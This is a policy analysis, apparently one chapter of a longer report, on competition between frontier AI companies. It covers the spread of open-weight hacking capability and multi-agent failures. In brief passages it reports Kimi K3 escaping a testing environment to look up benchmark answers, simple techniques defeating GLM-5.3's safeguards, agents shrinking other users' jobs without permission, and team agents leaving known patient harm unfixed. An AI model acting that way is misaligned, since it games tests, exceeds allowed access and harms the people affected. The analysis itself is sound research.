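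These numbers are illustrative. Gan takes the 75% risk and the 18-month takeoff from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research. He then sets the strength of the competition so that the companies in the model choose that amount. He concludes that competition explains most of the speed. But companies that underestimated the danger might choose the same speed, and a frank risk assessment could help them a great deal. The model can't reproduce the assumed race if the risk at full speed is below about 12% or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months.

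Even so, the comparison between safety work and speed is useful because it doesn't require anyone to be negligent. Gan finds that extra competitors make the race more dangerous, and Armstrong and colleagues usually find the same. In Gan's calibrated examples, this holds even when each company slows down a little as others join.

In Gan's model, if all companies published their discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, companies publish late and omit a lot. Gan also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make restraint harder to maintain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes a similar form of secrecy, in which companies see a rival's new capabilities only after a delay.

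These results needn't contradict those of Armstrong and colleagues. In a single race, a team that learns a rival is close has a reason to cut corners. When companies interact repeatedly, the same knowledge lets them check whether a rival has kept its word and respond if it hasn't. So information is most likely to help when the companies already have an agreement to enforce.

### Conditional offers to slow down

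In September 2026, the heads of several leading companies said publicly that they wanted a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as employees, whatever its rivals did. But his proposed limits on the rate of progress required companies to coordinate, and he wanted governments to support that coordination.

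OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, also agreed. So did Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*).

Their replies fit a coordination game, where each company would rather slow down together than race. They also fit a prisoner's dilemma, because such statements are easy to make and a company in that position would gladly encourage its rivals to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and objects to letting the industry police itself. A common slowdown could protect the leader's position, even if the leader proposed it sincerely.

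Outside evaluators could help distinguish a real commitment from a convenient one by letting rivals check what a company is doing. But even a verified slowdown would not be stable in a prisoner's dilemma without some penalty for abandoning it.

The companies also faced a legal obstacle, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements but said companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation before starting work. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that four paying AI subscribers sued the four companies in California on 18 September, six days after these exchanges. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow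 down and that slower progress makes the subscriptions less valuable.

A longer version of the same article (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination to July, when senior employees of several companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asking the government to support a global effort. The plaintiffs object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with collective restraint, but not to a company slowing down by itself.

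Scorecards also rely on individual accountability, which is much less effective than a common commitment in both Armstrong's and Gan's models. If the plaintiffs are right about the law, companies are free to restrain themselves individually but need the government's help to make a common commitment. The plaintiffs' concern is still reasonable, because rivals who agree to compete less may be protecting their profits, and outsiders would find it hard to tell. The plaintiffs also don't oppose asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), so both sides might accept a speed limit if a government set it.

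The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement six companies signed that September, set no such limit. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan expects the accord's audits to reduce risk somewhat if they lead to more safety work, but not to slow the race, because each company still gains just as much from going faster.

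### Would a careful company do better to leave?

Some people who accept this picture of a race conclude that careful people should not take part. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Bengio asked safety-minded employees to resign. He accepted that they had real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argued that companies' safety efforts were not slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

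Bengio's appeal followed resignations at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left in September, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. It also reports that important staff who remained publicly endorsed the view that companies might be racing towards catastrophe. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's worst partly through luck. If so, a clean record is weaker evidence of a company's carefulness than it seems.

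Amodei argues the opposite, that a careful company can make overall risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist. His race to the top also includes safety methods that others can adopt and detailed public accounts of the dangers. He says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that it would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

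Suppose one team leaves the five-team race, again with μ = 1 and e = 0.5, and nobody replaces it. The other four raise their safety level from 0.4 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 50%. The team that left does slightly better by its own values, because it can expect 0.25 from a rival's safe success, compared with 0.24 if it had stayed. But if a new team takes its place, the risk returns to 60%, and the team that left expects only 0.20. The case for leaving is therefore much stronger if the company's customers, investors and researchers would not help a new competitor catch up.

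Now suppose the careful team stays and publishes research that lets every team take the same precautions with less delay. If the research halved the slowdown from a given level of safety, all five teams would choose 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall to 20%. Even cutting the slowdown by a little more than 20% would do more good than the team's departure. This is the best argument for Amodei's view, but it applies only to research that nobody outside a frontier company would have produced anyway. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build safer AI, is partly an attempt to show that outsiders can do this work.

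Enmity also matters, because a company that considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster gains nothing by leaving the race, however much its departure would reduce the risk. Bengio describes American companies that each believe they must arrive first and claim that only they would use the technology morally, an argument he rejects. Amodei's fear that authoritarian states will get there first is a different concern, but it would have a similar effect in the model by making some rivals' victories look intolerable.

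An employee's resignation, unlike a company's departure, leaves the company in the race. If careful employees resign and their company's safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the company wins more often, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 63% before any rival reacts. To offset this increase, resignations would have to slow the company, strengthen safety work elsewhere or help bring about regulation. Bengio hopes for some of these effects, but there is little evidence so far about how large they are.

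Benton is moving to METR, which Amodei names as the kind of independent evaluator that companies should let in. There he could keep some of an insider's access without helping a company win.

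## Open release: how a restricted capability becomes widely available

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the outcome depends only on the winner's precautions. But real AI companies keep going after a rival gets ahead. They usually reach the same abilities some months later, and some then publish their models' weights. The ability to find and exploit software flaws spread this way during 2026. In April, the model best at it was one that Anthropic had restricted. By November, several models that anyone could download had much of the same ability.

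### From Mythos to Kimi

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of software flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could repair flaws before attackers found them. It warned that similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to developers less committed to safety.

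The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview was a step up on an already fast trend. One AISI test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. AISI names OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alongside Mythos Preview as showing some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has observed. Epoch AI dates GPT-5.5's release to 23 April, just over two weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

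Open-weight models took longer. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the company published the weights. They used the same simulated network that AISI had used for Mythos Preview. In the table, the figures for Mythos Preview come from Stephenson Harwood and the rest from CAISI (2026):

| Model | Access | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
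|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Selected organisations | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, June | Open weights | 11 | not given |
| Kimi K3, July | Open weights | 17 | 1 |
| Best US models by July | Closed | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the top two |

The network had no active defenders, so these figures don't show how a model would do against a well-guarded company. On a separate test of turning known flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either task.

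Two months later, another open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had come much closer to Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could, and that simple techniques usually defeated its safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

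Moonshot was more careful with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. During training, the company noticed that the model was steadily improving at exploiting flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Moonshot removed both, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and compared the result with a version trained without the removal. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's own test:

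| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, almost seven months after Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview. Moonshot can no longer stop anyone from trying to train the missing skills back in.

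### Was anyone negligent?

Anthropic is hard to fault for how it released Mythos Preview. Even if it had not built the model, GPT-5.5 suggests that another company would have reached similar abilities almost immediately. Moonshot measured a dangerous skill, reduced it at some loss to itself and published the comparison, which few developers have done. It also acted on its stated aim of not releasing open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as reported in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). By Moonshot's account, K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

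Z.ai's conduct is the hardest to defend, since its safeguards did little to limit misuse. But better safeguards would mainly have reduced misuse by customers who used GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's own service, because a skilled attacker with the weights could have retrained the model to ignore the safeguards.

| Company | Conduct | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Restricted Mythos Preview and gave defenders early access | C+ |
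| Z.ai | Published GLM-5.3 with weak safeguards | D- |
| DeepSeek | Published V4.1-Flash, which beat K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test | F |
| Moonshot | Removed hacking data and published the effect | Not graded |

The reviewers rank Anthropic above Z.ai and could mark Z.ai down for GLM-5.3 in a later edition, but they did not grade Moonshot. If they had, they would probably have given it credit for the data removal. They would also have had to consider an incident in August when, Constantin reports, Kimi K3 escaped a closed testing environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. That resembles the incident for which they assessed Alibaba.

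Even if Z.ai and DeepSeek had earned better grades by following Moonshot's principle and filtering their data equally well, open-weight models might still have scored around 80% on Moonshot's test by November, compared with 33% in July. The principle prevents an open model from setting a new record, but it lets Moonshot publish more capable models whenever Anthropic or OpenAI advances. Every company could therefore follow its own rules while dangerous abilities reached the public about as fast as the closed frontier advanced.

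### How capabilities spread

Training gets cheaper as chips improve and developers find more efficient methods. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two results: an access effect, where more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, where a developer with the same budget can reach a higher level. If the cost of a given result halved every year, a model that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million in three years, which would bring it within reach of many more companies. A company that still spent $100 million would then have eight times the money needed to train that model, and could build a more capable one.

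The largest spenders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, even while older ones spread. Pilz and colleagues conclude that these companies have a particular duty to test for new dangers and share what they learn, and that governments should prepare for dangerous capabilities to become widely available. Grades are reasonably well suited to judging whether companies fulfil that duty, because only a few companies are at the frontier. They are poorly suited to helping governments prepare, because the access effect depends on the price of computing and the number of capable developers.

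Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 half a year later, although Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about eleven times as much computing to train. This gap suggests how strong the effect can be, but the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and efficiency may not explain the whole difference. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the frontier within about a year.

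Published methods speed this up. When Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, it also released a technical report and some of the software it uses to run large models and groups of AI agents. Moonshot claims the new design gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of computing power, according to The Decoder. Other developers can now adopt the design without repeating the research. In Gan's model of the race, immediate publication slows companies down because nobody can get ahead. Immediate publication would also give everyone a dangerous capability sooner.

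A developer can also learn from a stronger model without seeing its weights or methods. In distillation, it sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies commonly and legitimately use this technique to make smaller versions of their own models, but it can also transfer a competitor's expensive progress at a much lower price. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was far behind American models at hacking. That would make sense if closed companies' filters had blocked the most dangerous answers, leaving little for a competitor to copy. But Moonshot says its own training produced most of the missing skill in K3.1 Pro within about three months, so such filters probably couldn't do more than delay the spread.

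Theft is the simplest route, because a thief gets the whole model at once and might never tell anyone. Restricting access to a model doesn't protect against theft unless the company can also secure its computers.

Open release has a similar effect on access, but the developer does it deliberately and publicly. It is also permanent, because nobody can recall weights that people around the world have already copied. With a closed model, a government can make the company withdraw it, as the United States briefly did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

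A grader can check whether a company secures its weights, limits distillation and tests a model before publishing it. Independent discovery is the hardest case, because a second developer can reach the same capability without any contact with the first. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to general skill at coding and reasoning, and Moonshot found much the same in its own model. Almost every frontier developer is trying to improve those skills, so even companies with no interest in hacking are likely to produce models that are good at it.

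### How far behind are open-weight models?

The capability lag is the time between a capability's first appearance at one developer and its appearance elsewhere. Recent estimates for open-weight models range from about two months to ten:

| Estimate | Lag | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 4 November 2026 | 64 days | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day its weights came out |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | The same model, 29 days later |
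| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months | General ability, averaged since January |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | about 4.4 months | Length of task a model can complete |
| AISI, on GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | Hacking |
| Barry, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Hacking, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months, or 8 to 10 | Public tests, or private ones |

The first two rows come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each open model, Raschka counts the days between the release of the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old at the time. Until someone releases a better open model, the lag grows by one day every day, which is how it reached 93 days. If developers released a new open model every 120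 days, and each matched a closed model that was 60 days old, the lag would swing between 60 and 180 days and average 120. Two researchers could therefore report very different lags while agreeing on the facts.

The lag also depends on the skill. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure but far behind the best models at hacking. CAISI found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, whose overall ability matched a closed model from December 2025 and whose hacking ability matched one from February 2026. A government therefore can't use a single average to predict how soon a particular danger will arrive.

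*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were much further behind on the eight private benchmarks than on the public ones. Developers may have trained on questions from the public tests, or chosen methods that do well on them, so public scores can make a model look stronger than it is. This is a reason to take AISI's results seriously, since it runs its own tests. The gap it found still varied by task, with GLM-5.2 about four months behind on narrow hacking problems and seven months behind on long simulated attacks.

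AISI also found that the lag had shrunk. It had been six to ten months for earlier open models. Barry's longer figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* comes from different tests and a later open model, so it doesn't show that the lag has started growing again. It may partly reflect the size of Anthropic's advance with Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI estimates was about seven months ahead of the trend. A leap that large lengthens the lag even if open models keep improving at the same rate.

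Old tests can hide such leaps. The research firm SemiAnalysis groups tests by when they were informative. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 had almost caught up with GPT-4o on the tests of its era, but developers of closed models had already moved on to models that reason at length. The AI newsletter Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" for this reason.

The gap in ability between open and closed models can also grow while the lag stays the same. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates that a lag of 4.4 months lets closed models handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the pace of progress doubled, the same lag would let them handle tasks about three times as long. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

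None of these figures includes the time between a developer finishing a model and releasing it. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic had finished a model three months before releasing it, the true lag behind the frontier would be three months longer than his method shows.

### Time to prepare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that permanently preventing a capability from spreading would require increasingly intrusive controls, because the capability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. She proposes treating its first appearance as a warning and using the buffer to make society harder to attack.

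In Project Glasswing, for example, defenders with access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software by late September, Fasano and colleagues report. Whether a buffer is long enough depends on how quickly people can repair what they find. The uncertainty in AISI's estimate of the lag, which ranges from four to seven months, therefore matters a great deal. Suppose there are 10,000 serious flaws and defenders fix 50 a day. After four months they would have fixed about 6,000, leaving 4,000 when attackers got a comparable model. After seven months they would have fixed them all.

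Fixing a flaw also protects no one until the update reaches users. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on Firefox flaws after they were fixed but before users had the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Faster updates would therefore help almost as much as a longer lag before open release. No scorecard of AI companies would count them, because browser makers, hospitals and electricity companies have to do the work.

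The buffer for a capability ends when the first adequate open model appears. Raschka's 64 days is therefore more relevant for planning than his 93, since anyone could already download K3.1 Pro by December. In practice, the buffer starts only when defenders learn that the capability exists. Anthropic lengthened it by announcing Mythos Preview early and describing what the model could do. A company that kept the same model secret would have left defenders with less time, even if it guarded the weights perfectly.

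This is a point in favour of having a careful company in the lead. If Z.ai had been the first to reach Mythos-level hacking and had published the weights immediately, there would have been almost no buffer. Amodei's argument for leading the race is stronger here than for loss of control, where a dangerous model can do harm before anyone else has a copy. But a careful leader shortens the next buffer if its advances push competitors to move faster. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

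### When one release is enough

A dangerous capability becomes public as soon as one developer publishes it, even if all the others decide not to. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses cases in which several well-intentioned people each estimate whether an action would do more good than harm, and any of them can carry it out alone. If the action is actually harmful, someone who overestimates its value enough will go ahead, even if most of the others judge it correctly. The more people who can act, the more likely it is that at least one will make a large enough mistake.

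Suppose that publishing a certain model would be harmful, and that each of N developers independently has a probability p of deciding to publish it anyway. The earlier formula for total risk, with the same p for everyone, then gives the chance of a release:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

| Developers able to release | Chance of release if each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

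If each of ten developers makes the right decision 95% of the time, each would deserve an excellent grade, but there is still a 40% chance that at least one of them makes the harmful release. To lower that chance to 5%, each developer would have to reduce its own chance of making the release from 5% to about 0.5%.

The developers' decisions are probably not independent, which could make a release either less or more likely. If all the developers relied on the same mistaken study, they might all publish or all hold back, and the chance of a release would stay close to 5%. But a developer that expects somebody else to publish soon may see little point in waiting. If that belief raised each developer's chance of publishing from 5% to 10%, the chance that at least one of the ten publishes would rise from 40% to 65%.

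Developers also don't all have the same p, and several companies publish weights as a matter of strategy. With nine developers at 5% and a tenth at 90%, the chance of at least one release is 94%, and the other nine hardly affect it. The recent history of hacking models looks more like this than like a series of rare misjudgements. Developers also face the decision again with every new generation of models. If three developers each face it four times a year, with an independent 5% chance of a harmful release each time, the chance of at least one harmful release within the year is 46%.

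Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which each person gives weight to what the others would decide. They could do this by talking to each other, following a majority, or deferring to an institution. If at least six of the ten developers had to agree before anyone published, and each independently had a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of a harmful release would fall to about three in a million. But the majority could also be wrong and block something useful. Bostrom and colleagues recognise the reverse problem, in which any one person can veto an action that would benefit everyone.

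The word "curse" applies only if release is harmful. When release is beneficial, the ability to act alone protects the public against a group that is too cautious or that profits from keeping a technology to itself.

### The case for openness

Supporters of open release argue that it is usually beneficial. Mozilla cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, which has no real commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. A commercial service might never have offered either tool. These examples are weak evidence about frontier models, though. A model that fits on a phone can identify a sick leaf without being any good at breaking into a network, so a government could restrict the most dangerous releases and leave such projects alone.

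The security argument does concern the strongest models. Anthropic chose who would receive Mythos Preview first, and its main partners were some of the largest companies in the world. Moonshot argues that open weights let many more organisations inspect their software, including old systems that nobody has looked at for years. They can do this on their own machines, without sending sensitive code to another company. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more.

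Papadatos of SaferAI replies in the same article that this is overstated. A ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, while a hospital can't replace its systems nearly as fast. His objection is strongest in the first months after a release. Over several years, cheap tools for finding flaws could well favour defenders, who can check their software before they ship it.

A company can also widen access to a closed model without releasing it openly. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access to its strongest models for security professionals who pass its checks. This answers part of the complaint about Glasswing, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies, and a small organisation in a country that Anthropic distrusts may have no way to appeal. Concentrated control is itself a risk, and the risk grows as the models become more powerful.

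Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out the best-known test for disputes over open release in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They ask critics of open release to identify a specific threat and establish how serious it already is without open models. Critics should then consider existing defences, show how much risk open models add, assess how easily defenders could deal with that added risk, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to earlier studies of misuse and found most of them too incomplete to show how much risk open models added. This criticism was fair, since a model that repeats what anyone can find in a library adds very little danger.

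The evidence about hacking is now much better, and it supports different conclusions about different releases. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, the available alternatives included Kimi K3, which never achieved the most serious kind of attack in 41 test cases, so the release probably added a substantial capability. By the time Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, attackers could already download GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, so it is much harder to show that K3.1 Pro made things worse.

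Moonshot uses the leading closed models as the baseline for its own model, but a criminal can't use Claude or GPT as freely as a model on his own computer, because Anthropic and OpenAI can block requests and close accounts. A fairer baseline would be what an attacker could obtain and use without those controls. Even that baseline rises with every release, a problem Williams and colleagues warn about in comparisons between competitors.

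A developer could try to keep the benefits of openness and reduce the danger by publishing weights later. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service for twelve days before it released the weights. Waiting several months would have given defenders more time to use the model first, and the public would still have received the weights. But two comparable models were already available, so a longer wait by Moonshot alone would have protected very few people. Z.ai's decision in September had mattered more, and a common waiting period would have had to include Z.ai.

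## AI agents that behave well alone and cause harm together

Outsiders could measure GLM-5.3's hacking ability by testing that model alone. Other dangers appear only when several AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, act alongside each other. Each agent may pass every test its developer runs and still contribute to a bad result. Researchers have produced small failures of this kind in experiments, and trading programs took part in a very costly one in 2010. Some theorists also fear a much slower version, in which people lose influence over the economy and the state.

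### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts multi-agent failures by what the agents want. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. In conflict, agents have different but overlapping goals and reach an outcome that could be better for some of them without being worse for the others. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them to compete.

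Hammond and colleagues showed that two versions of one language model can fail to coordinate. They trained one version on American driving rules and the other on Indian rules. Drivers make way for an emergency vehicle by moving right under the American rules and left under the Indian ones. When the two versions drove together in a simulation, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without the extra training. Either version would have passed a test under the driving rules it was trained on.

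As an example of conflict, the report cites a 2024 test in which language models shared a lake, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. The report's example of collusion is German petrol stations, which began to adopt price-setting software widely in 2017. Where two stations competed, adoption raised margins by 28%. Testing one station's software without a rival could not have shown this effect, and the software was doing what the station's owner bought it to do, which was to set a profitable price.

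The distinction matters because greater capability may affect the three failures differently. Hammond and colleagues expect agents with a common goal to coordinate better as they become more capable, but the outcomes of conflict and collusion may get worse.

### A team in which nobody checks the whole

Agents that share a goal still have trouble. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude models with teams of copies of the same model. In the main task, the agents built a program to decide which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of these patients, 28 had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because that average pays for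 treating only 14 of the 100 patients.

Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent split it into eight parts and gave each to a different programmer agent. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times for each of five Claude models. Mythos Preview working alone caught 59 percentage points more cases than a team of its copies did, or about 16 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

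The order reversed in a second task, where the agents built a program to recommend 50 of 90 news articles and the most popular articles were mostly false. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So how a model behaves when it works alone doesn't predict how a team of its copies will behave, and neither does the team's behaviour on a different task.

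To find out why, the researchers had another Claude model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm and tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, Mythos Preview's teams did each of these less often than the single agent. Some agents that saw that the program was missing patients left the problem to another agent or argued that it didn't need fixing. Across the five models, these differences accounted statistically for 84% of the sepsis gap but only 16% of the gap on the news task, where the result fell just short of significance. The agents had some reason to behave this way. Each had been told to complete one part, and an agent that rewrites others' work uninvited can also be dangerous.

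The next table pools all five models and shows how far each arrangement raised the safety score above that of the ordinary team, in percentage points:

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
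| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document setting out safety requirements for the whole system. The safety lead was a programmer agent with authority to change any part of the program, and the manager wrote the document before dividing up the work. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems.

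Programs with higher safety scores cost more because they treat more patients. Srinivasan and colleagues reasonably use the single agent's choice as their standard, but a hospital could defend a different balance between safety and cost.

Testing one model would have missed this problem, but a single company could have found it by testing the team of agents it planned to use, so a grader could ask companies for such tests. The study doesn't show whether a team would be more willing than a single agent to help with a weapon, or worse at noticing an attempt to escape human control. The harm consisted of errors on stored records, and every team used one developer's models and worked for one owner. That owner could appoint a safety lead, but nobody has the same authority over agents that belong to different people.

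### When every user has a separate agent

Agents with different owners are the subject of a study by Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), *Worse Together*. They built 77 scenarios in four settings where several users wanted more than a shared resource could provide. Either one agent served all the users, or each user had a separate agent. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could send each other messages:

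| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the maximum | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a queue before a software release | Value of merged work, as a share of the maximum | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients seeking places in a full clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

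In the fourth setting, users ordered food or booked trips together, and one user made a special request. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents.

The failures took different forms. As groups sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Yet runs with such interference usually completed work of greater total value than runs of the same scenario without it. A grader who judged each agent's conduct separately would have marked these agents down for interference that usually accompanied a better group result.

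In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always received the special request but had often not read it before ordering. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed orders with a check on the ordering platform that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With the check, 73% of Opus 5's reruns honoured the request, compared with 46% without it. Appointing a lead agent made almost no difference here, though it had helped a great deal with the computing budget. In the clinic, stricter instructions raised Opus 5's separate agents to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. Separate agents therefore do not necessarily do worse than a single agent, but each setting needed a different fix.

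The researchers chose requests that a current model could handle by itself, so testing one agent with one user would have revealed little. A company could test groups of its own agents, but to learn how they behave with competitors' agents, it would need those agents too. The operator of the clinic's calendar or the ordering platform is better placed to notice trouble and can sometimes prevent it, as the payment check did, but no scorecard of AI developers covers those operators.

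The losses in these scenarios were unfinished jobs and missed appointments, and no user was trying to hurt anyone. Paliskara and colleagues argue that such failures carry a chance of catastrophe, but their experiments don't measure that chance. Larger experiments would be expensive. Running 74 of the scenarios just once with separate Opus 5 agents requires processing about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

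*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows why tests of individual agents can fail. Groups of nine agents chose where to send their requests, and a group could complete up to eight jobs. In one version of the experiment, all nine agents in a group saw the same number in their instructions, while in the other, each saw a different number. Both versions used the same set of prompts overall and differed only in how the prompts were grouped.

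Agents using OpenAI's Sol model chose the more popular option almost equally often in both versions, 160 and 158 times out of 216. But groups whose members saw the same number completed 5.12 jobs on average, while mixed groups completed 7.25. Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed this difference, because it depended on whether agents in the same group made the same choice at the same time.

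### The flash crash of 2010

Identical reactions are also a danger in financial markets. Critch and Russell cite the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Hammond and colleagues recount that markets fell by about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and that trading volume was almost eight times as high as at the same time the previous day.

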